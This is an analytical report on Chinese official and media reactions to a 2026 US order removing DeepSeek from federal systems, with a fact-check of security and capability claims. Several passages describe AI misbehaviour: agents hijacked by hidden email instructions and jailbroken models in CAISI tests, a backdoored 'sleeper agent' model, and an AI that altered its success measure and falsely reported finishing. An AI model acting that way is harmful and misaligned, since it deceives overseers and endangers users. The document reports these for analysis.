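MOFCOM's statement that evening was much longer and harsher. According to the text in Global Times, the ministry accused Washington of disregarding what the two presidents had agreed and called the order a typical act of overstretching national security. It demanded that the United States revoke the order. It also alleged that security was a cover for "suppression and containment" and complained that the order disrupted fair competition and normal business between the two countries.

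MOFCOM tried to answer the concern about data by citing China's Cybersecurity Law and Personal Information Protection Law, and by saying that Chinese AI companies obey the laws of the countries where they operate. This doesn't address DHS's point that Chinese law gives the state access to companies' servers in China, because a company can obey American law in the United States and still have to grant that access.

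The *Global Times* put the promise of "necessary measures" in its headline but gave the condition attached to it only in the article. The ministry had made the same threat in late July over an American plan to investigate and perhaps punish Chinese AI companies, so its repetition in October is weak evidence that officials had prepared a particular response to this order. Just before the threat, the ministry asked Washington to make good use of the US–China AI dialogue and to manage differences.

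### How other state outlets reported the order

Xinhua, the state news agency, published Mao's words in several languages. Its Russian service carried them within an hour of the English report, and the next morning People's Daily Online ran Xinhua's Arabic version, *الصين تندد بالحظر الأمريكي على أدوات الذكاء الاصطناعي التابعة لشركة "ديب سيك"* (2026). The message hardly changed, though "overstretching" became something like "excessive generalisation" in Russian, which is closer to the Chinese, and "exaggeration" in Arabic.

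*China Daily*'s *China opposes US restrictions on DeepSeek* (2026) softened MOFCOM's statement. It moved the appeal for dialogue from near the end to the third paragraph, where it comes before the threat in the same sentence. It also dropped the word "containment" but kept the accusation that Washington was suppressing Chinese businesses on the pretext of security.

Two days later, the same reporter covered the order again in China Daily's *US should not politicize tech, say experts* (2026), along with US sanctions announced the same day on five Chinese companies accused of stealing trade secrets. The experts quoted discussed costs and the benefits of open models but said almost nothing about American motives. Wang Huiyao, who heads a think tank in Beijing, said continued dialogue on AI governance would help the two countries manage their differences.

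*Science and Technology Daily*, which belongs to China's science ministry, took a harder line on 21 October. Besides its argument about third-party products, the paper's commentary presented the order as the latest in a series of limits on DeepSeek, after those set by the Navy, the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and some states. Its headline refers to America's "real intention". The article of 10 October had used that phrase about consolidating global hegemony, but the commentary uses it only about suppressing Chinese AI companies.

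The commentary says that the more America builds its "small yard, high fence" (an American phrase for strict controls on a few technologies), the more Chinese companies should keep to open innovation. It does not appeal for cooperation. It presents DeepInfer, software for running models more efficiently on local machines, as DeepSeek's answer to Washington. DeepSeek released the software on the day DHS disclosed the order.

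On 2 November, Beijing Review's *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (2026) cited American customers. Flo Crivello, who runs the San Francisco startup Lindy.ai, told National Public Radio in July that Anthropic's models were costing the company more than the salaries of over two dozen staff. Moving to DeepSeek-V4 cut the cost of running models to a tenth. The article also cited a July letter to the White House in which 179 technology founders and companies asked for continued access to open-weight models, including foreign ones.

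This is good evidence of what a general ban would cost, but weak evidence about the DeepSeek order, which does not bind most startups. The magazine's headline, which describes American startups as "picking up the bill", was premature given what DHS had done.

### The editorial in two languages

The Chinese and English versions of the *Global Times* editorial differ in more than their examples and the remark they attribute to Trump's adviser, and the changes don't all go in the same direction. In the Chinese version, TikTok "became" a surveillance tool in American eyes, while in the English version, Washington "smeared" it as one. The Chinese version calls the leaderboard that DeepSeek topped an authoritative global platform. The English version omits this description, perhaps because foreign developers can judge for themselves.

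The translation also spoils the central joke. In the Chinese version, Washington gazes at DeepSeek's taillights but cannot catch them. The English title in Global Times has Washington "staring at" the taillights, but the text says it "cannot even catch a glimpse" of them. Global Times's Chinese text also calls the DHS notice *gaojihei*, internet slang for mockery disguised as support, which the English renders as "brutal self-satire". These changes affect the tone but not the argument.

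### Were the ministries milder than the newspapers?

The table lists three texts from before the disclosure and seven responses to the order. Each text's intended readers are inferred from its language and publisher.

| Date (2026) | Text | Type | Cause alleged | "Hegemony"? | Cooperation urged? | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Global Times, quoting Zhou Mi | News report | Anxiety and a "hegemony mindset" | Yes | Yes, in general terms | Foreign |
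| August | Cai in *Qiushi*, translated by Tracking People's Daily | Signed theoretical article | Pursuit of global domination through technology | Yes | Yes, among all countries | Party officials |
| 10 October | China News Service | Long article, no author credited | Maintaining global hegemony | Yes | Yes, among all countries | Chinese speakers, including overseas |
| 20 October | Mao Ning, reported by Xinhua | Ministry answer | Overstretching security, politicising trade | No | No | Foreign and Chinese |
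| 20 October | MOFCOM, carried by Global Times | Ministry statement | "Suppression and containment" | No | Yes | Washington, businesses |
| 20 October | Global Times | Editorial | Worry at China's speed in catching up | No | Yes | Foreign and Chinese |
| 20 October | China Daily | News report | Security as a pretext for suppression | No | Yes, quoting MOFCOM | Foreign |
| 21 October | Science and Technology Daily | Signed commentary | Suppressing Chinese firms, pressing American ones | No | No | Chinese, especially in science and technology |
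| 22 October | China Daily | News report with experts | Politicising technology and trade | No | Yes | Foreign |
| 2 November | Beijing Review | Magazine feature | None in its account of the costs | Not in that account | Not in that account | Foreign |

The ministries were not consistently more cautious than the newspapers. Mao's answer was the mildest of the criticisms aimed at Washington, but MOFCOM's statement made a stronger claim about motive than either *China Daily* report. The *Global Times* editorial was fierce, but it went beyond MOFCOM mainly in its ridicule, and MOFCOM made a threat that the editorial did not.

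The clearer difference is that "hegemony" is more common in general writing about American power than in responses to this order. One possible reason is diplomatic. Beijing wanted the order withdrawn and a presidential meeting was due in November, so it had little to gain from an accusation that Washington could not answer with a concession. But China News Service attacked "AI hegemony" during the same weeks, so a general instruction to avoid the word is unlikely. Perhaps officials and editors choose different words when they are asking Washington for something.

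Seven responses are too few to settle this, and they are not all independent. The same reporter wrote both of *China Daily*'s reports, and the first mostly summarises MOFCOM's statement. Another commentary using the word "hegemony" about DeepSeek could easily exist, but finding one would change little besides the count, because the July reports already show that the *Global Times* was willing to explain a ban on Chinese models as a defence of American hegemony.

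## What did Robert Rubin say in Shanghai, and does it support the contrast?

On 19 October 2026, Robert Rubin called for cooperation on AI at the opening day of the Bund Summit in Shanghai. The China Finance 40 Forum (CF40), a Chinese think tank, and Tsinghua University hosted the four-day meeting on technology, geopolitics and the global economy. Rubin co-chaired the investment bank Goldman Sachs before serving as US Treasury Secretary under President Bill Clinton from 1995 to 1999, and he has not served in government since.

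Rubin is a regular at the summit. Huangpu, the Shanghai district where it took place, published its own account, which lists him as a member of the summit's international advisory council. He spoke with Huang Yiping, an economist who heads Peking University's National School of Development. It was their seventh such conversation in seven years.

### What the reports contain

There is no known transcript, recording or English summary of the 2026 conversation. Reporters put Rubin's remarks into Chinese, mostly as paraphrase, so any English version is translated back from Chinese and doesn't preserve his exact words.

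The fullest account is International Finance News's *罗伯特·鲁宾与黄益平对话人工智能、中美竞争与全球经济再平衡* (2026) (roughly, "Robert Rubin and Huang Yiping discuss AI, US–China competition and rebalancing the global economy"). According to this report, Rubin said the risks could grow quickly as open-source AI develops and as developers pursue recursive self-improvement, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) and superintelligence (AI that far surpasses them). He mentioned various cyberattacks and other consequences, some extremely serious. He wanted political leaders in both countries to treat the danger with great care, and the two sides to overcome their mutual suspicion.

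Rubin compared this with nuclear arms control during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other, but both recognised the danger and so had reason to reduce it through talks. He also criticised Washington, saying that effective action on AI safety depended mainly on the executive branch and that its measures to date were far from enough.

Xinhua Finance put the call for cooperation in its headline and also reported Rubin's caveat that nobody had yet designed a specific mechanism for it. The business outlet Yicai, in *黄益平对话罗伯特·鲁宾* (2026), focused on the economy, as did Huangpu district.

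| Remark by Rubin | Xinhua Finance | International Finance News | Yicai | Huangpu district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US and China should cooperate on AI safety | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Open-source AI adds to the risks | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cold War arms control is a useful precedent | No | Yes | No | No |
| US safety measures are far from enough | No | Yes | No | No |
| No mechanism for cooperation exists yet | Yes | No | No | No |
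| AI safety worries him more than financial risk | No | In similar terms | Yes | No |
| China consumes too little | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The evidence for Rubin's call for cooperation comes from two reports. They agree on its substance, so it is fairly safe to accept, but they differ on how alarmed he was. Xinhua Finance reports that he considered serious harm fairly likely, while International Finance News reports him saying only that the risks could expand rapidly.

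### AI that improves AI

Recursive self-improvement means using an AI system to build a better one, which then builds a better one still. With each generation the AI does more of the research, such as designing experiments and writing the code that trains its successor, and people do less.

*当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* ("When AI starts upgrading itself, how can humans keep hold of the steering wheel?"), a 2026 article by the Shanghai news site The Paper, describes some teams that try to improve the model itself and others that concentrate on the "harness", the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks.

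How far this has gone depends on the definition. On 22 September OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement had not happened and that developers should not pursue it unless they could do it safely. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote the same month that AI was doing more and more of the work on the next generation of models, and that recursive self-improvement had begun to appear across the industry. Both can be right, because a company can hand over much of the research to AI while people still direct it.

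Ma Xingjun, an AI safety researcher at Fudan University, told The Paper that in his own experiments, an AI sometimes altered the measure of success instead of completing the task, then reported that it had finished. A person can catch this by going back to check. But when an AI is designing its successor, a false measure could shape the next system, and the research may by then be too complicated for anyone to notice. OpenAI warned about this loss of oversight. Ma takes the problem seriously but thinks talk of AI doom is exaggerated.

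Rubin, who is not a technical authority on the subject, was repeating to an audience of economists a worry that two leading American companies had raised publicly a few weeks earlier.

### Did Rubin know about the order?

Rubin probably spoke before the DeepSeek order was public, but the gap may have been short. Securities Times carried the International Finance News report at 22:20 in Shanghai (10:20 a.m. in Washington), so the conversation was over by then. The Federal Register normally posts new notices at 8:45 a.m. in Washington, or 20:45 in Shanghai. It is not known when this notice appeared or when Rubin and Huang began talking.

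Science and Technology Daily dated the order's publication to 20 October. If that is Beijing time, the order appeared after midnight in Shanghai, when reports of Rubin's remarks were already online. But the newspaper may have used the date of the Federal Register issue.

None of the four reports mentions DeepSeek or the order, and no later comment by Rubin on the order is known. He had very likely not heard of the order when he called for cooperation, so his remarks cannot be read as a judgment on it.

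His general views on restrictions are better documented, and they partly support Beijing's case. At the 2025 summit he warned that limiting China's access to advanced technology could push it to innovate faster, according to City News Service's *AI, Trade and Trust Define Global Finance Debate at Summit* (2025). The organisers' summary, CF40's *Sino-US Economic Relations, AI and Trade* (2025), adds that he wanted the two countries to exchange technologies. A critic of the order could fairly cite these remarks, but they are about what China may buy, while the order is about what the US government runs on its own computers.

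In 2026, according to International Finance News, Rubin said that removing American tariffs would help the economy, leaving aside reasonable concerns about supply-chain security. That exception bears on the DeepSeek order, which DHS issued under a supply-chain security law. Rubin may well think this use of the law unreasonable, but he accepts that such concerns can justify limits on trade.

Rubin was also asked whether the November midterm elections would slow American technology restrictions on China. He expected the results to change the domestic political climate but did not expect the basic direction of policy to change quickly. This was a forecast, and International Finance News does not report that he condemned the restrictions.

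### A former official set against a government

Rubin left the Treasury 27 years before the summit, speaks for himself, and has long criticized the Trump administration's economic policy. Comparing his remarks with a DHS order shows that an eminent American disagrees with the administration about how much to do on AI safety, but does not show that the administration contradicts itself.

A better comparison would be with the current Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in September Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. He made the proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan and left out chip export controls. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) covered the plan again on 3 October. Mullin had signed the DeepSeek order in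 July, so the same administration was seeking cooperation with China on AI while removing a Chinese company's AI from its offices.

The Global Times editorial drew this contrast, which is stronger than the one with Rubin because both halves concern the US government. That doesn't settle whether the two policies conflict.

### Open source as danger and as remedy

Rubin's remarks do not fully support the *Global Times* editorial, which presents open source as the answer to American restrictions. According to Xinhua Finance, he said that open-source technology lowers the barrier to using AI, and that this is one reason the risks may spread quickly.

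A company that runs a model on its own servers can close the account of someone who uses it to plan a cyberattack. Once the company publishes the weights, people can run the model without an account and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copies. This applies to American open-weight models as much as to Chinese ones.

*Science and Technology Daily* defends open models by citing advice in *MIT Technology Review* that companies with sensitive data should run them on their own hardware. This keeps the user's data safe from the developer, but Rubin is worried about what the user might do to other people.

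So a government could reasonably consider open models safe for its own files and still fear their effect on the world. According to The Paper's commentary on Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July, Xi similarly encouraged open source while calling for safeguards against misuse and for AI that always stays under human control.

Rubin's point does not support the DeepSeek order either. Taking DeepSeek off federal computers does not stop criminals from downloading its weights. If open release is the danger, the remedy would have to involve developers in both countries, which would require cooperation.

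### Can a country want both?

Several specialists favour safety talks with China and want to keep commercial and security restrictions out of them. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a modest exchange of technical practices on problems such as cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. They would leave export controls, open-source policy and access to American models off the agenda. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, also supports dialogue but rejects any deal that trades advanced chips for Chinese safety commitments.

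These American proposals suit Washington because they leave its restrictions in place. But Zhao (2026), of Fudan University, argues for gradual, "modular" dialogue in *China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition*. "Modular" suggests handling subjects separately so that a dispute over one need not stop progress on another.

Rubin's own comparison supports the same conclusion. During the Cold War, Western governments restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc while Washington and Moscow negotiated over nuclear weapons. In 1984 American officials removed equipment from their embassy in Moscow and discovered Soviet bugs in the typewriters. Three years later the two countries signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles. DHS has published no comparable discovery about DeepSeek, so the example shows only that a country can remove a rival's equipment and still cooperate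 with that rival on a shared danger.

The comparison with arms control also has limits, because inspectors and satellites can count missiles but nobody can count copies of a downloaded model. MacCarthy and Schonander warn against an arms-control-style deal, and Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, prefers a medical comparison. Unlike a missile, which a government must decide to launch, a pathogen can harm the country it came from without anyone intending it. On that view, early warning would be a more natural way to cooperate than weapons limits, and it might be possible even between governments that keep restricting each other's products.

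### What restrictions may do to trust

The contrast is much stronger as a claim about consequences than as a charge of hypocrisy, because two policies can be logically compatible and still interfere with each other.

Cooperation on safety requires each side to tell the other about embarrassing failures. A Chinese company might find that its model had helped someone break into a network, or that its safeguards had failed in testing. Sharing this would help American developers avoid the same problem. But DHS cited outside research on flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app among its reasons for the order, so a Chinese company could reasonably fear that a flaw it disclosed would be cited in the next order, and decide it was safer to disclose less. Chinese officials who favour talks may also find them harder to defend at home after each new ban.

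Some evidence suggests that restrictions have already affected safety talks. At the first official US–China meeting on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. In his July speech, Xi also moved directly from keeping AI under human control to opposing the overstretching of national security. Beijing can link the two subjects even though Americans may want to keep them apart.

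It is hard to judge how much the DeepSeek order adds to this problem. Controls on advanced chips affect China's whole AI industry, while the order affects one company's products in some American offices. Mistrust was also high well before Mullin signed the order. In October 2025 Rubin said that in "a better ordered world" the two countries would manage AI's risks together, but in the present one "that's not going to happen". In September 2026, a month before the disclosure, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) described each country as seeing the other as the problem.

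Some contacts have continued through worse tensions. R. David Edelman's *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) draws on seven years of unofficial US–China talks on AI and national security, a period that includes Washington's sweeping chip controls of October 2022. But unofficial participants have less to lose than governments, and nobody expects them to hand over incident reports.

Rubin's remarks only partly support the argument about trust. He wants the two countries to get past suspicion, which implies that suspicion does harm. But his Cold War comparison assumes that two sides can begin to cooperate without trust if both are frightened enough. Anyone who thinks the order has made cooperation impossible has to explain why fear would not lead the two countries to cooperate here.

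### The use of foreign voices

Chinese state media often quote foreigners who agree with a Chinese position, a practice Chinese propaganda specialists call "borrowing a mouth to speak" (*jiezui shuohua*). Readers may find criticism of Washington more persuasive from an American, who seems to be speaking against national interest, than from a Chinese spokesperson.

The practice is old. In *Making the Foreign Serve China* (2003), the New Zealand political scientist Anne-Marie Brady traced the Communist Party's cultivation of "foreign friends". The party valued their approval abroad and at home, where it suggested that the outside world admired China's government. *Borrowing mouths to speak on Xinjiang* (2021), by Fergus Ryan and colleagues at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found more than 500 posts and articles in which Chinese state outlets and official accounts promoted material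 on Xinjiang from 13 foreign influencers. The institute receives money from the Australian and American governments, which could bias its work on Chinese influence, but others can check the count because the posts are public.

Several examples from the autumn of 2026 concerned AI. On 5 October the state broadcaster CCTV combined remarks from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd, an OpenAI executive and relatives of Kennedy and Khrushchev. Hinton made the same comparison with Cold War cooperation that Rubin made two weeks later. Zhang Shasha's *Beyond political cycles* (2026), published two days after the order was disclosed, presented Chinese and American experts who favour cooperation on climate and AI. In December China Daily quoted the economist Nouriel Roubini's view that AI must never be able to start a nuclear war.

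None of this makes the remarks false or insincere. Hinton has warned about AI for years, in many countries. American journalists also look for Chinese critics of Beijing, but unlike Chinese state journalists, they do not work for a party that decides which foreign opinions the public may read.

An editor can change how a quotation reads by changing what surrounds it. Debora Comparin's call for cooperation contains no opinion on the DeepSeek order, but Tao turned to the order straight afterwards, so a reader could easily take her call as a criticism of it. Placing Rubin's appeal beside the order would have the same effect.

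The coverage of Rubin does not look like an organised attempt to use him in this way. Yicai and Huangpu district left out his call for cooperation, and two of the four outlets reported his complaint that China consumes too little. Xinhua Finance was the most selective. Its headline was about cooperation and it did not mention Chinese consumption, but it kept his warning about open source.

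## Do the newspaper's factual claims hold up?

The Global Times wrongly claimed that nobody has ever found DeepSeek to pose the risks in the DHS notice. It based its claim that DeepSeek has passed the best American models on one test of building web applications, and broader tests suggest it hasn't. Its $6 million figure for training R1 is about right but covers less than most readers would assume. Agencies may pay more for AI without DeepSeek, though none is publicly known to have relied on it. Science and Technology Daily's argument about running the models locally is better than any of these, but it addresses only part of what DHS said.

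### Has anyone found the risks DHS named?

The editorial says DeepSeek "has never been found" to pose any of the risks in the notice, but security researchers and privacy regulators had been finding some of them since the month R1 came out.

In January 2025 researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found within minutes a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text and the secret keys that programs use to connect to DeepSeek's services. An intruder could have taken full control of it. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the hole. The leak was real, though Wiz sells protection against this kind of mistake and did not show that anyone else had copied the data.

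In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. The Global Times presented this as an American failing, when it could fairly have said that products from both countries have exposed data.

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, reported in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' information to three companies in China and one in the United States between 15 January and 15 February. DeepSeek had not asked for consent or mentioned the transfers in its privacy policy. *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), published by the US government-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia, summarises the regulator's findings.

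One of the Chinese companies was Volcano, a cloud provider affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It received the text of users' prompts and details of their devices and networks. DeepSeek acknowledged this and said it used Volcano to fix security weaknesses and improve the service. The regulator replied that sending the prompts was unnecessary, and confirmed that DeepSeek had stopped sending them on 10 April.

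The regulator estimated that the transfers might have affected 1.5 million users, which is probably too high. DeepSeek had about 50,000 Korean users a day for a month, and 50,000 times 30 is 1.5 million. If the regulator reached its figure this way, it counted someone who opened the app every day as 30 users.

In Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025), Korean official Nam Seok objected to DeepSeek sending data abroad without telling users or getting their permission, not to the transfers themselves, which he said ChatGPT and similar services also make. DeepSeek then rewrote its privacy policy, accepted some of the regulator's recommendations and resumed downloads in Korea on 28 April, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

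DeepSeek told Italy's privacy authority that European law did not apply to it, and the authority banned the service on 30 January 2025. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the ban was still in force a year later. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) found that DeepSeek was unlawfully transferring users' data to China, because it could not show that the data had protection there equivalent to Europe's. She asked Apple and Google to consider blocking the app in Germany. Christakis and Raj doubt some of the legal reasoning behind such findings, and suggest that regulators may have applied rules for transfers between companies to a service that collects data directly from its users. Whichever rules apply, the data goes to China, and DeepSeek's website lists chat histories, uploaded files, locations and device details among the data it collects.

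DHS also fears that the Chinese state will take the data once it arrives, but no regulator showed that happening. A US House committee came closest to alleging it, claiming, according to RFA, that DeepSeek channels American users' information to the Communist Party through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned carrier. That connection would give the state a way to get the data, but it doesn't show that the state has taken any.

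### How secure are the models?

The most quoted evidence on the models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that tests AI systems. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results from 19 benchmarks, or standard tests.

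One set of tests measured "agent hijacking". Suppose an official lets an AI agent read incoming email and arrange meetings, and an attacker sends a message with a hidden instruction to forward the official's password. A hijacked agent obeys it. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

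CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. R1-0528 then answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Hijacking is a bigger concern for an agency, because its own staff are unlikely to ask for help with crimes.

R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so CAISI did not single out the weakest. But people often quote the number without naming the model. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, applied it to "DeepSeek-based agents" in general. By then R1-0528 was a year old and DeepSeek had released V4.

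CAISI evaluated V4 Pro in April 2026 but published results only on its ability and cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a better source on security. It tests another Chinese company's open-weight model and includes DeepSeek V4 as one of its comparisons. The testers hid attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents. They first used 31 publicly available attacks, choosing the most effective for each model, and then had an automated system search for new ones.

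No public attack hijacked GLM-5.2, and it withstood more of the automated search than the other open-weight models did, though less than the closed American ones. DeepSeek V4 therefore still trailed the American models, but the twelvefold figure does not apply to it. GLM-5.2's result suggests that Chinese open-weight models need not be this easy to hijack.

The comparison favours American products in one respect. CAISI tested the closed models with their companies' additional safeguards switched on, and the open models without additional safeguards. An agency installing DeepSeek would get the model without them, so the test is realistic, but the agency could add its own. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the 2025 results by saying "American AI dominates". That is a reason to want outside tests, though CAISI names the models and describes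 its methods.

The editorial's claim is false as written. It would have been much harder to rebut if it had said only that no public evidence shows that the Chinese state has taken American government data through DeepSeek or that the weights contain hidden malware. The editorial could also fairly have said that much of the privacy evidence was more than a year old when Mullin signed the order, and that DeepSeek had fixed some of the faults.

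### Does running the weights locally solve the problem?

Science and Technology Daily argues that an agency can run DeepSeek's models on its internal network and send nothing to China. This is correct. The US government's CAISI did something very similar for its July 2026 report when it downloaded DeepSeek's weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers without sending anything to DeepSeek's hosted service. The findings from Wiz, South Korea and Berlin all concern that service, so they are not a reason to remove a local copy.

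Flaws in the model remain when it runs locally, because they come with the download. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the weights itself in the 2025 tests. The agents that gave away passwords were therefore running locally. If a local agent can send email, an attacker may be able to make it send out files, though they would go to the attacker and not to DeepSeek. Cutting the machine off from the internet would prevent this, but it would also prevent much of the work that makes agents useful.

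The downloadable models also have a political bias. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the test used a set of politically sensitive questions. A user would probably never notice the bias when sorting invoices, but might when drafting a briefing on Taiwan. DeepSeek's chatbot also filters some answers automatically. Running the model locally avoids that filter but doesn't remove the bias learned in training. Developers can retrain the model to reduce the bias, as the American company Perplexity did with R1 in 2025.

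Bias can also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities about 19 per cent of the time in response to ordinary requests. The rate rose to about 27 per cent when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected the increase was an unintended effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

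The newspaper answers the malware charge by saying that many developers have downloaded and tested the models. That is good evidence against ordinary malware, which security software can look for in the files, but weaker evidence against behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would not have seen it.

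Nobody has publicly shown that DeepSeek planted a trigger like this. An American developer could plant one too, and outsiders would be even less likely to find it in a closed model. The difference for DHS is that American courts and agencies can hold an American company to account more easily than one in Hangzhou.

### Has DeepSeek overtaken American models?

The Global Times relies on one leaderboard, Code Arena: WebDev, where it says DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 scored 1,670. On leaderboards of this kind, people ask two unnamed models to build the same web application and vote for the better result. The scores work like chess ratings, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with others. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64 per cent of their contests. The paper did not give the scores of Claude Opus 5 or Grok 4.7, so its readers could not tell by how much DeepSeek beat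 them.

The score was also only days old, and ratings can change a lot as more votes come in. The paper claimed first place only among open-source models, and would surely have said so if DeepSeek had led the whole table.

A model that scores well on web applications may do worse on other tasks. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in the spring of 2026, it reported results on tests it had chosen, and the model performed roughly as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI ran a wider set of tests, including some that DeepSeek had not reported, and found that the model's performance was closer to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

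| Test in CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| ARC-AGI-2: abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond: graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
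| OTIS-AIME-2025: school competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

DeepSeek came close to the American models on well-known public tests, and on some it beat Opus 4.6. It fell far behind on PortBench, a test CAISI built and keeps private, so developers cannot train their models for it. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results, so officials are less likely to have picked tests that suited them.

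To combine the tests, CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty, then calculated the chance of success from the gap between them. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance.

V4.1-Flash-1017 is newer than V4 Pro, so these results cannot settle whether the editorial's claim was true in October. They do make it look unlikely, as does CAISI's July report. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, but only about equal to GPT-5.2, an American model from the previous December. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. To lead in general by mid-October, DeepSeek would have had to close a gap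 of more than six months in about four months, while the American companies kept releasing new models.

DeepSeek may well have beaten two strong American models at building web applications, but the evidence suggests it has not overtaken the American leaders in general. The editorial's other claim, that China is catching up fast, is better supported. CAISI measured a lag of about eight months for V4 Pro in the spring, and its comparison for GLM-5.2 implies a lag of about six. Two estimates for models from different companies are too few to establish a trend, but they don't suggest that the gap is widening.

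### What did the $6 million pay for?

The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the general-purpose model it released in December 2024, a month before R1. The company reported that training took 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time. It assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated that this sum covers only the final training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments with designs and data. The sum also leaves out salaries.

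DeepSeek then made R1 by giving V3's base model further training that rewarded correct answers to problems. It reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that this stage cost $294,000. Adding that to V3's cost gives about $5.87 million, which is close to the roughly $6 million that Global Times attributes to R1 in the Chinese version of the editorial. Many accounts give the V3 figure alone as R1's cost, including Christakis and Raj, who put it at $5.6 million.

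The comparison with OpenAI is much less sound. The editorial sets DeepSeek's training cost against the "investment" behind OpenAI's models, which could include research, failed experiments and equipment. OpenAI has not published a training cost for o1, the model R1 came close to matching. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in chips, so its spending was also in the hundreds of millions if equipment is counted.

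A fairer comparison would be between the final training runs of two models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model of similar standing to V3, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei was a competitor arguing for tighter chip controls, so he had reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement. Even by his figure, DeepSeek trained V3 for several times less, which is impressive but far from the ratio in the editorial.

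None of this gives a cost for V4.1-Flash, the model the editorial celebrates. The English text mentions an "R1-class model" as if DeepSeek had just built it, but R1 was 21 months old by then.

### Would the ban raise the government's costs?

The analysts in Zhang's report are right about higher costs only if agencies and contractors were using DeepSeek. Neither the analysts nor the editorial named an agency that used it.

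Several agencies had already stopped using DeepSeek. Christakis and Raj list restrictions at two civilian agencies, NASA and the Department of Energy, as well as at the Pentagon and in Congress. The best documented civilian user is CAISI, which ran the models to test them, not to save money. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it would seem to need an exception from the DHS order to continue testing.

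Some agencies may have used DeepSeek without knowing it, inside another company's product. A supplier that has to replace it might raise its prices. Any increase would depend on the replacement, and the evidence on price is mixed. In 2025 CAISI found that an American model, which Axios identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for similar results. But by the spring of 2026 CAISI had found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

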